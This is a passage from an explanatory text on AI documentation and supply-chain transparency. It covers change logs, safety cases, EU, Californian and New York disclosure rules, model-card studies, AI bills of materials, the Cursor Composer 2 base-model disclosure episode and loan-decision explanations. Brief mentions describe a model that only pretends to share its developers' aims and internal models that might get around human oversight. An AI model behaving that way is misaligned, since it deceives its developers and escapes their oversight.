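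The *change log* runs from release until the provider retires the system. For each new version, the engineers record what they changed and why, who approved the change, which tests they repeated and which other documents they revised. Deployers need the log to decide whether they can still rely on their earlier checks, and investigators need it to identify which version produced a particular decision. Most systems are static and stay the same until someone replaces the model. Others are dynamic and keep learning from new data while in use, so a version number doesn't identify exactly what produced a given score. The provider of a dynamic system has to save copies of the model at regular intervals and log when it saved them.

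### Assurance cases

Someone could read all six documents and still not know whether the model is good enough to use, because the documents contain facts and the reader has to work out what follows from them. An *assurance case* makes that reasoning explicit. It consists of a claim about the system, the argument for the claim, and the evidence that supports each step of the argument. When the claim is that the system is safe enough, engineers call the assurance case a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds a further component, the scope within which the case holds.

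For the bank's model, a small assurance case might look like this:

- **Claim:** among applicants who would repay, the model refuses those over 65 at a rate no more than two percentage points above the rate for everyone else.
- **Argument:** the difference was smaller than that in a test; the people in the test data resemble the bank's applicants; and the bank uses the same version that the company tested.
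- **Evidence:** the test record, the datasheet and the change log.
- **Scope:** version 2.1, for unsecured personal loans.

Setting out the argument exposes a weak step. The test data covers only borrowers, because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. Borrowers may be quite different from the people whom every lender refused. The test record could report both rates correctly without revealing this problem. To address it, the bank can narrow the claim to applicants who resemble past borrowers. It could also lend to a small random sample of applicants the model would refuse and see how many repay, though this would cost some money.

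Real safety cases have many layers, with each claim resting on smaller ones. Ostmann and Dorobantu mention two established ways of setting them out, "Claims, Arguments, Evidence" and "Goal Structuring Notation". In the industries that developed safety cases, engineers also estimate how much confidence each part deserves and revise the case throughout the system's life. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI researchers for misunderstanding what safety cases are and why those industries use them. It illustrates a better approach with two hazards: a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

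OpenAI is the most prominent recent example of a company taking up safety cases. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways as their abilities grow. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards that a safety case could draw on. OpenAI contains models in isolated computing environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and guards against misuse after release.

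A model card describes a finished model, but a safety case for training has to convince someone while the company can still stop training. The case is weaker if the company only has to convince itself, because people who want a project to continue are not the best judges of an argument for continuing it.

An assurance case is more useful when someone without a stake in the project has the job of finding flaws in it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the Ministry of Defence had accepted its safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people preparing the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years. They missed the dangers that the exercise was supposed to find.

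### What the law requires, and who gets to read it

The law often requires providers to document a system without having to publish the documents. A provider may have to publish a document, send it to an authority, or keep it in case an authority asks for it. The table shows how three sets of rules divide these duties.

| Rules | Published | Sent to an authority | Kept in case an authority asks |
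|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems such as credit scoring | Entry in an EU database | – | Technical documentation (Annex IV) |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Summary of the content used for training | Safety framework and model reports, for the most capable models whose providers follow the Code of Practice | Technical documentation (Annex XI) |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Unredacted versions of what the developer published |

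Article 11 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation before putting a system on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which overlap heavily with the six documents. The provider must describe the system's purpose and version, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and how the data was obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned. The documentation must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It also covers human oversight, risk management, changes over the system's life, the standards applied and the plan for monitoring the system in use.

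The provider must keep this file for ten years after the system goes on the market. In some cases a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised by a government to assess products, examines the file first, but for credit scoring and recruitment the provider assesses its own system. The file for the bank's model could therefore go unread for ten years unless an authority asked for it. The loan applicant can look up the system in the EU database, which would give its purpose and a short description of its inputs and logic, but no test reports.

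Smaller firms may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The Act originally gave this option to small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees. According to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), an industry group's guide, the July 2026 amendment extended it to "small mid-cap" companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover under €150 million. These firms can write less, but they still have to know the same things about their systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) warns that the high-risk obligations remain unchanged despite the later deadlines, and that the underlying documentation takes time to build.

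Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Under Annex XI, the provider must document the model's tasks, architecture and size, its training process, the type and origin of its data, the computing power used for training, and its known or estimated energy consumption. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must also include their evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must give the file to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. Another annex sets out a second file, for firms that build on the model. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare either file unless the model carries systemic risk.

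The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, includes a standard form for the Annex XI information. Companies that sign the code agree to keep old versions of the completed form for ten years. This is useful because an investigator usually wants to know what a company knew about a model on a certain date, and an updated form may no longer show that.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, emphasises publication more. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish any significant change within 30 days, with a justification. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report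 summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full text for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe the kind of information they removed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

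A company can satisfy several of these laws with one document, as OpenAI's response shows. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its internal practice and in places goes beyond what the law requires.

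A framework of this kind belongs to the procedural and governance levels of the matrix. It sets out what a company intends to do with its models in general. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that nine companies' policies included *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. A reader can learn from such a policy when the company promises to test, but has to find the results in the report on a particular model. None of this helps the loan applicant, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act are about catastrophes and a credit-scoring model falls far below their thresholds.

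### How documentation goes wrong

A common mistake is to write the records afterwards. Suppose the software company tests its model, finds that it wrongly refuses 9.6% of good applicants, and only then writes a requirements document with a limit of 10%. The document looks the same as one whose limit was honestly set before the test. Recorded reasons also become less accurate, because people who reconstruct a decision a year later tend to make it seem tidier than it was.

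Ostmann and Dorobantu point out that software-generated audit trails can make some process information more reliable and easier to verify, and reduce the cost of recording it. An audit trail would show when someone deleted 70,000 files and whether that was before or after a certain test. It wouldn't show why, so the engineer still has to write down the reason at the time, in a sentence or two.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest early study of model documentation, examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 the site held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a model card. This is about 43%, although the paper gives 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

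The researchers used keywords to detect which standard sections each card contained:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained a model and left out how well it worked and where it failed. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections they filled in discussed results, so about 4% of all cards did. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers classified sentences and could have missed results that appeared only in a table. When developers reported results, they tended to give one overall figure, which can hide poor performance for a particular group.

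Software wrote about 85% of the environmental sections, because two tools for building models automatically added a standard text on carbon emissions to the model card. The share of cards with an environmental section was rising, as was the share with a training section, while the shares for the other sections were falling. Automation can evidently fill in a section when the tool already has the number. There was no comparable tool for the limitations section, which requires a person to think about how the model might fail and then admit it publicly.

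Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards change what people do. They chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, and one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. To stop a few very popular models from dominating, they divided each model's weekly downloads by its own earlier average. The estimated effect of a card was then:

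effect = (change in downloads for models with new cards) − (change in downloads for the other models)

In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly. In the first, larger batch, the new cards had no effect on downloads, which rose by 2.2% with new cards and 2.4% without.

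The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. The experiment produced one positive result from 16 models and none from 26, so it leaves open whether cards increase use. Downloads are also a poor measure of a card's value, because a good limitations section ought to deter some people from using the model.

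The study describes Hugging Face in 2022, when many of the developers were hobbyists or students, so it is weak evidence of what companies document now. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at a smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face cards and found the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation measures in more than 90% of them. About 60% mentioned uses for which the model was unsuitable, and only about 20% had anything on interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's workings. The two studies used different samples and categories, so the newer study's much higher figure for evaluation doesn't prove that practice has improved. In both, developers were more likely to provide technical facts they already had than information that required extra work or judgement.

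Documents also go out of date. A model card is easy to revise, which Liang and colleagues count among its advantages over an academic paper, but somebody has to do it. Suppose the software company retrains the scoring model in June on newer loans and leaves the March card online. The card may have been accurate when the developers wrote it, but the bank's risk team now relies on error rates for a model the bank no longer uses. If the applicant's lawyer asks for the test results behind her refusal in July, the bank may unknowingly send the wrong ones.

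The company can prevent most of this by treating documents as part of the release. It can put the model's exact version on every card and test record, and set up its software to block a new version until someone has updated the card or confirmed that it still applies. The bank can store the version number with each decision. A card can also go out of date without retraining. If the bank starts lending to students, the version number stays the same, but the company's tests may not have included anyone like the new applicants.

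## Identifying and disclosing who supplied each part of a system

The documents on the bank's scoring model come mostly from the software company and describe its own work, but its product may well contain other firms' work too. Suppose the product also reads applicants' bank statements and sorts the payments into categories such as wages, rent and gambling, whose totals the scoring model uses. The software company bought this statement reader from a specialist firm, which had made it from a *base model*, a general model that another organisation adapts into its own model or product.

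The table follows the statement reader from its raw data to the bank. A *fine-tuner* continues training a base model on narrower data, and an *integrator* combines models and other software into a finished product.

| Position | In the bank's system | What it controls | What only it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | A budgeting app that sold its customers' bank statements | Which records it sells, and on what terms | Whether its customers agreed to this use |
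| Data workers | Staff at a labelling firm who marked each payment as wages, rent and so on | How to label doubtful cases | Which payments confused them, and how long they had for each |
| Base model developer | The company that trained the general language model | The original training data and the licence | What that data contains, and which flaws its own tests found |
| Fine-tuner | The specialist firm | The further training, and which version of the base to use | What it tried and abandoned |
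| Hosting company | A cloud company that runs the reader | Where the model runs and who can reach the servers | Its outages and security breaches |
| Integrator | The software company | How the parts fit together | How an error in one part affects the score |
| Deployer | The bank | The threshold for refusal and the human checks | What happens to real applicants, and what they complain about |

The labelling firm is the hardest of these for the bank to identify, and it could easily be the source of an applicant's problem. If its staff had eight seconds to label each payment and a rule that wages arrive on the same day every month, they would have labelled many self-employed people's earnings as "other income", and the reader would have learned to do the same. Any of the staff could quickly explain this to the bank, but the bank doesn't know they exist.

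*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes systems that an organisation builds itself, systems that send requests to another company's model, and systems that a developer builds or fine-tunes for a customer. An organisation that only sends requests has no copy of the model, so it relies on the supplier to announce changes.

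No map can include every supplier. Brown cites an analysis which found that Caffe, a program for building neural networks, relied on more than 130 software libraries. A workable rule is to map a supplier if replacing its contribution could change the system's outputs, or if its licence or location could cause the bank legal trouble. The libraries can go in a machine-readable list.

### Parts, suppliers and responsibilities

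A buyer who asks for "supply chain transparency" might want to know what parts a system contains, who supplied them, or who must act when one fails. The software company could tell the bank that its product contains statement reader 1.4, a language model with seven billion parameters, and that a specialist firm made the reader from another company's base model. The bank also needs an agreed division of responsibilities, because these facts don't establish who must act when the reader mistakes an applicant's maternity pay for a loan. Under such an agreement, the bank corrects her file, the software company switches off the faulty reader, and the specialist firm retrains it.

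A company can disclose any one of these without the others. If the software company accepted responsibility for every fault, the applicant might be satisfied, but the bank's security team still could not find out whether a newly discovered flaw in a certain base model affected the bank.

Brown calls the difficulty of assigning responsibility after a failure the "many hands" problem. A small change by one organisation can have large effects elsewhere in the chain, so it is hard to say who caused the harm. Organisations can avoid some of the argument by deciding in advance who investigates, who makes repairs and who tells the applicant, none of which requires knowing the cause.

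### The AI bill of materials

Manufacturers have long used a bill of materials to list the components of a product. Software firms adopted the idea as the *software bill of materials*, or SBOM. When someone finds a security flaw in a common component, a firm with good SBOMs can search them to see which of its products contain that component. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets.

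The most detailed government guidance comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which published its minimum elements for AI on 12 May. The cybersecurity agencies of all seven G7 countries contributed, together with the European Commission. Their list has 50 fields in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Fields | What the bank can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | Author, version, date and digital signature of the list; name and version of its format and of the tool that made it; stage of development at which the author made it; which component includes or derives from which | Who wrote the list, and whether anyone has altered it |
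| System (9) | Name, producer, version, date, components, data flow, data usage, inputs and outputs, intended area of application | Which outside services receive applicants' data |
| Models (13) | Name, identifier, version, date, producer, description, hash and hash algorithm, model properties, inputs and outputs, training methods, licence, links to documents | Which base model lies underneath, and on what terms |
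| Datasets (10) | Name, identifier, description, content, hash, provenance, statistics, sensitivity, related software and datasets, licence | Where the data came from and whether it includes personal records |
| Infrastructure (2) | Software needed to run the system; link to a list of hardware | What else could break or need an update |
| Security (4) | Controls, certifications, security policy, known vulnerabilities | How the producer protects the system |
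| Performance (2) | Security measures, such as resistance to manipulation; operational measures, such as uptime | How reliably the system runs |

A *hash* is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, so the bank can check that the model it runs is the one on the list. The author and the producer have separate fields because they may be different organisations. For example, a bank could write its own list for a product whose maker refuses to supply one, though it would have to leave much of the list unknown.

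Here is a shortened specimen for the statement reader, with invented names:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| SBOM author and date | The software company, 3 March 2026 |
| Model name and version | Statement reader 1.4 |
| Model producer | BaseCo (original training); ReaderCo (fine-tuning) |
| Model description | Sorts payments on bank statements; unreliable for irregular wages; derived from BaseCo-7B, version 2 |
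| Model hash | 9f2c…e71a (SHA-256) |
| Model licence | BaseCo licence; products must display the base model's name |
| Dataset provenance | Statements from a budgeting app, under a commercial agreement; LabelCo labelled 40,000 payments |
| Dataset sensitivity | Personal financial data |
| Dataset licence | Unknown |

Under the G7 guidance, authors should mark certain missing items, such as a version number or a hash, as unknown. The practice makes sense for every field. "Unknown" may be the most useful entry, because the bank then knows what to ask about before it signs. An empty field might only mean that the author forgot it.

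The specimen also shows some weaknesses in the list. The base model has no field of its own, so its name appears in the description, where the G7 group asks for the model's "lineage". The labelling firm appears only because the author chose to mention it under provenance. The list has no field specifically for the hosting company's name, and none for responsibilities. The producer field can help someone find a contact for security concerns, but it won't help an applicant whose maternity pay counted against her.

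The two dominant formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has had separate profiles for AI models and datasets since version 3.0. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, has a component type for models and lets the author attach a model card. Software can read either format, so a buyer should specify which one it wants, and which version.

The G7 list is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that using it could help companies meet some of their obligations under the AI Act. The G7 list supplements an ordinary SBOM. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), which also covers AI software, replaced the 2021 American list of minimum elements for SBOMs in July. SBOMs are also becoming a legal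 requirement in Europe. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include one in their technical documentation.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that the G7's "minimum elements" aren't really a minimum, because nobody has to include them. They also find some fields too open-ended. One supplier could fill in "security controls" with a sentence and another with a forty-page report, and both would have completed the field. They fear that this uncertainty could lead some firms to do too little and others to collect data that hardly helps manage risk.

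They propose a shorter baseline that suppliers and customers would agree on in an open process, as happened with ordinary SBOMs. Until that exists, a buyer can write a baseline into its own contract. Six fields would cover much of what the bank needs: producer, version, lineage, hash, licence and dataset provenance.

### Scoring how visible each contributor is

A bill of materials can name every supplier and still give the bank very little information about some of them. In *A Framework for Fostering Transparency in Shared Artificial Intelligence Models*, Barclay, Taylor and colleagues (2020) proposed a score for how much is known about suppliers, adapted from a measure that Maria Caridi and colleagues had developed for manufacturing. Caridi's method requires twelve judgements about the information available on each supplier, and gives more weight to suppliers that are closer or more important.

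Barclay and colleagues reduced the twelve judgements to three and gave every contributor the same weight. The assessor reads whatever documentation comes with the model and scores each contributor from 1 to 4:

| Score | Quantity of information | Freshness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too little to use | Never updated | Shown to be wrong |
| 2 | Some gaps | Out of date | Probably wrong |
| 3 | Enough for confidence | Updated after each change | Probably right |
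| 4 | Enough to check the claims | Checked in real time | Supported by verifiable evidence |

Two formulas combine the scores:

quality = √(accuracy × freshness)

visibility = √(quantity × quality)

Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root gives a lower result than averaging them when they are uneven. Information with an accuracy of 4 and a freshness of 1 has a quality of 2, whereas an average would give 2.5. The whole system's score is the average visibility of its contributors.

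The bank might score the statement reader as follows. For brevity, this example counts the base model's developer as a single contributor, though Barclay and colleagues would review that model's supply chain separately.

| Contributor | Quantity | Freshness | Accuracy | Quality | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeting app | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.45 | 2.71 |
| Labelling firm | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 1.32 |
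| Base model developer | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.46 | 3.22 |
| Specialist firm | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.46 |
| **Average** | | | | | **2.68** |

For the labelling firm, quality is √(3 × 1) = 1.73 and visibility is √(1 × 1.73) = 1.32. The average of 2.68 looks respectable even though the bank knows almost nothing about the labelling, so the bank should check the lowest score as well as the average.

A worse problem is that a supplier can improve its score by hiding its weakest contributor. If the specialist firm had never mentioned the labelling firm, the bank would have scored only three contributors, and the average would have risen to 3.13. In *Quantifying Transparency of Machine Learning Systems through Analysis of Contributions*, which describes an earlier version of the method, Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that a user of a poorly documented model probably couldn't identify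 every contributor, but assumed for their example that the user could. The bank can fix this by drawing the map first and scoring any position it can't fill as 1 on everything. An unnamed labelling firm would then lower the average to 2.60.

The scores are also subjective. For the same imaginary model with sparse documentation, the 2019 paper gives an accuracy score of 2 and the 2020 paper gives a 3, which raises the total from 1.19 to 1.31. The difference is small, but the same research group produced both scores using the same scale.

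The method is better at finding gaps than at ranking models. Barclay and colleagues tried it on a copy of GoogleNet, an image classifier, on the website ModelHub. The link to the model's origin was broken, and nobody could check every picture that an automated process had collected from search engines. DistilBERT, a small language model, scored 3.12 even though one of its sources, a collection of books, was no longer publicly available in its original form. In their invented examples, an in-house model drops from 3.67 to 2.90 after a few years as staff leave and records age, below a well-documented outside model at 3.46. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that it will always understand the models it builds.

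### Cursor and the missing base model

Cursor, a widely used AI coding tool, launched its own model for writing software, Composer 2, on 19 March 2026 without naming the supplier of the model it was built on. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), the launch post gave prices and test scores, described Composer 2 as "frontier-level", and credited its progress to Cursor's first run of continued pretraining, which has to start from an existing model.

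According to the news site VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn found the name within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a proxy server, a program that can record what passes between two others. The traffic contained an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model, and it quickly did so again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery.

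Cursor soon confirmed it. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to do better with the next model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

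Moonshot's statement resolves whether Cursor had permission to use Kimi K2.5, but not whether it gave the required credit. The model has a modified MIT licence, which allows commercial use but requires very large products to display the model's name. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met the attribution terms at launch. The commercial agreement could have set different terms, so the licence alone isn't enough to determine whether Cursor met its obligations.

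Cursor disclosed much more after people complained that it had not named its base model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), also from March, names Kimi K2.5 as the base and explains that Cursor chose it after testing candidates on coding knowledge, on keeping track of a program's state, and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor then named the base model in its launch announcement for Composer 2.5, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*. But *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, still lists the data for Cursor's additional training as undisclosed.

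The omission affected some groups more than others. Someone using Composer 2 to write a website lost little, since the price and the quality of the code stayed the same. It mattered more to corporate buyers, because a company with rules about Chinese suppliers couldn't apply them, and a security team that read about a flaw in Kimi wouldn't have known to check Cursor. Researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from Cursor's training and how much from a better base model. Moonshot lost public credit for its work, at least for a few hours.

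Buyers also needed the name of the hosting company, because the company that trained a model may not be the one that receives their data. An open model can run on anyone's servers, and according to Moonshot, Cursor used those of Fireworks, an American company. Someone who learned only that the base model was Chinese might have assumed that Cursor was sending customers' code to China.

VentureBeat argues that the base model matters less than people think because Cursor did so much further training. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, makes a similar case for Composer 2.5, reporting that 85% of its computing power went into Cursor's additional training.

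These percentages measure effort rather than influence. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 started from the same saved copy of Kimi K2.5, but the base's share fell from about 25% to 15% because Cursor trained for longer on top of it. Cursor's technical report also contains evidence that the starting point matters. Cursor gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of extra pretraining, then put each through identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning also did better after it.

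Post-training may explain most of the difference between Composer 2 and its rivals, and Cursor deserves credit for it. But that is a much weaker reason for not naming the base model, because its licence still applies after further training and a hidden flaw in it may survive. Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, which would remove Moonshot as a supplier but leave the questions about data open.

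### What the law requires firms to tell one another

Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies it with a component, tool or service to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The software company could use this requirement to get the labelling rules from the specialist firm. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. For credit scoring, the Article 25 duties are among those postponed to December 2027.

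Under the same article, the bank generally becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the software company's system or substantially modifies it. In recruitment, it can also be hard to tell when these duties shift. The original provider must still cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

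Article 53 covers general-purpose models. The base model developer must give firms that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Annex XII sets the minimum:

- the model's intended tasks, and the kinds of system that can include it;
- its release date, licence and acceptable uses;
- its architecture, number of parameters, and types and maximum size of input and output;
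- the tools and instructions needed to integrate it;
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer selected it.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also agree to answer further requests from these firms, normally within 14 days. The bank has no right to the Annex XII file because it uses a finished system rather than building one, so it has to rely on the software company's instructions for use. The file is optional for open-source models without systemic risk, so even the specialist firm may have to rely on what the developer has published.

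Article 53 requires a *public summary of training content*, even for open-source models. The European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. The developer has to describe the public datasets, licensed and other private data, material scraped from websites, users' data and synthetic data it used. It must list the top 10% of scraped domains by the amount of content taken, though a small company can give a shorter list. It can say that it has commercial agreements for licensed data without naming the other party. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish the summary. A rights holder could use it to see whether a large website was scraped, but not whether a particular article was. Some developers disclose more than the template requires, and independent indexes score how much they disclose.

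Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes, as a rule of thumb, the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. By Robinson's figure, Cursor's training took about three times as much computing power as the original model's. If Composer 2 counts as general-purpose, which is debatable because it only writes code, Cursor would have to provide its own documentation and training summary in the EU, covering only what it had added.

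Finally, the provider of a high-risk system must register it in the EU database, giving its own name and contact details and a description of the system. Public authorities must also register their use of such a system, but a private bank doesn't have to. The loan applicant can therefore find the software company in the database only if she already knows which product the bank uses, and the entry won't list the base model developer or the labelling firm.

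### Where contracts and confidentiality stop information

Even with these duties, information tends to pass only between the parties to each contract. The bank has a contract with the software company but with nobody further up the chain. If the specialist firm promised the labelling firm confidentiality, the software company may be unable to pass on the labelling rules. Article 25 also preserves protections for trade secrets and confidential business information, so a written agreement can still omit some details.

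Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people at ten private organisations about the large language models they develop or use. Developers mentioned business secrets, the risk of attacks and the speed at which the models change as obstacles to accurate documentation. People who tested models for social bias also lacked information they needed, because from their position in the chain they could not find out who the customers and end-users were.

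The information people wanted depended on their jobs. Overall, 53% mentioned the design decisions behind a model, 47% the reasoning behind an output, and about 20% how a company handles customers' data. Only 2%, at most one or two people, wanted to know who had created the model, and they were end-users.

Balayn and colleagues rightly warn against basing legal duties on perceived needs alone. Several deployers told them that they didn't know what harms AI systems could cause, and so couldn't ask for the relevant information. People also tend not to ask about suppliers they have never heard of. Cursor's customers, for example, had little reason to ask about Moonshot on 18 March. A company that receives few questions might therefore wrongly conclude that hardly anyone cares about its suppliers.

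A buyer with some bargaining power can deal with part of this in its contract. The bank could ask for:

- a bill of materials with every release, containing the six fields it cares about;
- notice before the software company changes the base model or the hosting company;
- the same terms in the company's contracts with its own suppliers, so that they reach the labelling firm;
- a named contact for errors, with a deadline for a reply;
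- an auditor's right to see material that the bank itself may not.

Brown's third request, the most important and probably the hardest to get, is for regulators to mandate ways for information to flow down the supply chain and for complaints to travel back up to whoever is best placed to fix the fault. Brown argues that the companies serving customers directly may be small businesses without the power, access or ability to deal with every risk. A software company with thirty employees can't dictate terms to the developer of a leading base model. The bank would be the first to hear about the mistaken maternity pay, but only the specialist firm could retrain the reader.

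Someone also needs to check that suppliers comply with contract terms. Brown describes a Brazilian police investigation which found that a refiner had been extracting gold illegally from indigenous land since 2015, and that some of it may have ended up in phones and games consoles. Those supply chains already had codes of conduct and audits. Similarly, a clause requiring every supplier to obtain data lawfully doesn't show that they did, so someone has to ask to see the agreements under which they obtained it.

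Companies can keep the workings of their systems secret even in court. Brown cites an Associated Press investigation of an American company whose system detects gunshots and alerts the police. The company treated the system's workings as a trade secret and kept internal records from defence lawyers, who could not examine how it had produced the evidence against their clients. When Brown was writing, the EU was considering an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, but the Commission has since withdrawn it. A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, gives courts a similar power, but only in claims over injury, damaged property or lost data, so it would not help someone refused a loan.

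## Explaining one decision to the person it affects

The applicant still doesn't know which facts in her loan application counted against her. Before the bank chooses how to generate an explanation, it should work out what she will use it for.

| What she wants to do | What she has to learn |
|---|---|
| Understand the refusal | Which facts counted against her, and roughly how much |
| Correct an error | The exact data the bank used, and where it came from |
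| Contest the decision | Every factor that mattered, including those she can't change, and who can overturn the result |
| Do better next time | Which realistic change would be enough, and when |

An explanation that serves one purpose may fail another. Suppose the model marked people down for being over 60. "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" is useless as advice, so a bank that only wanted to be helpful might leave it out. But someone contesting the decision would need that sentence more than any other in the letter.

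She can spot a mistyped income, or a missed payment that belongs to someone with a similar name, only if the bank shows her its record.

### A score that fits on one line

Suppose the bank's model is simple enough to write out in full:

score = 0.2 + (0.04 × income in thousands) − (0.5 × missed payments) − (2 × debt ratio)

The bank approves anyone who scores 0 or above. Income is in euros a year, the model counts payments missed in the past two years, and the debt ratio is the share of income that goes on debt repayments. The applicant earns €30,000, has missed two payments and spends 40% of her income on repayments, so her score is:

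0.2 + 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.8 = −0.4

The terms of this sum are a poor guide to why she failed. Her income adds 1.2 to her score, so it looks like a strength even though most applicants earn more. To say that something counted against her, the bank has to compare her with somebody, such as the average applicant. That applicant earns €35,000, has missed 0.5 payments and has a debt ratio of 0.3, which gives a score of 0.75.

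### Feature attribution

A *feature attribution* divides a model's output into amounts credited to each input, or "feature". For a model that just adds up its terms, the bank takes the difference between the applicant and the average on each input and multiplies it by the input's weight:

| Input | Applicant | Average | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 35 | −5 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
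| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Debt ratio | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 | −2 | −0.20 |
| **Total** | | | | | **−1.15** |

The total equals the difference between the average applicant's 0.75 and her −0.4. Missed payments account for about two-thirds of that difference, so the bank can truthfully call them the main reason.

She could easily misread the table. The missed payments were not enough to cause the refusal by themselves, because someone with two missed payments who was average in every other way would score exactly 0 and get the loan. Nor would it be enough for her to bring her income up to the average, because that would raise her score only to −0.2 and the bank would refuse her again. An attribution divides up the shortfall from the average, not the shortfall from the threshold.

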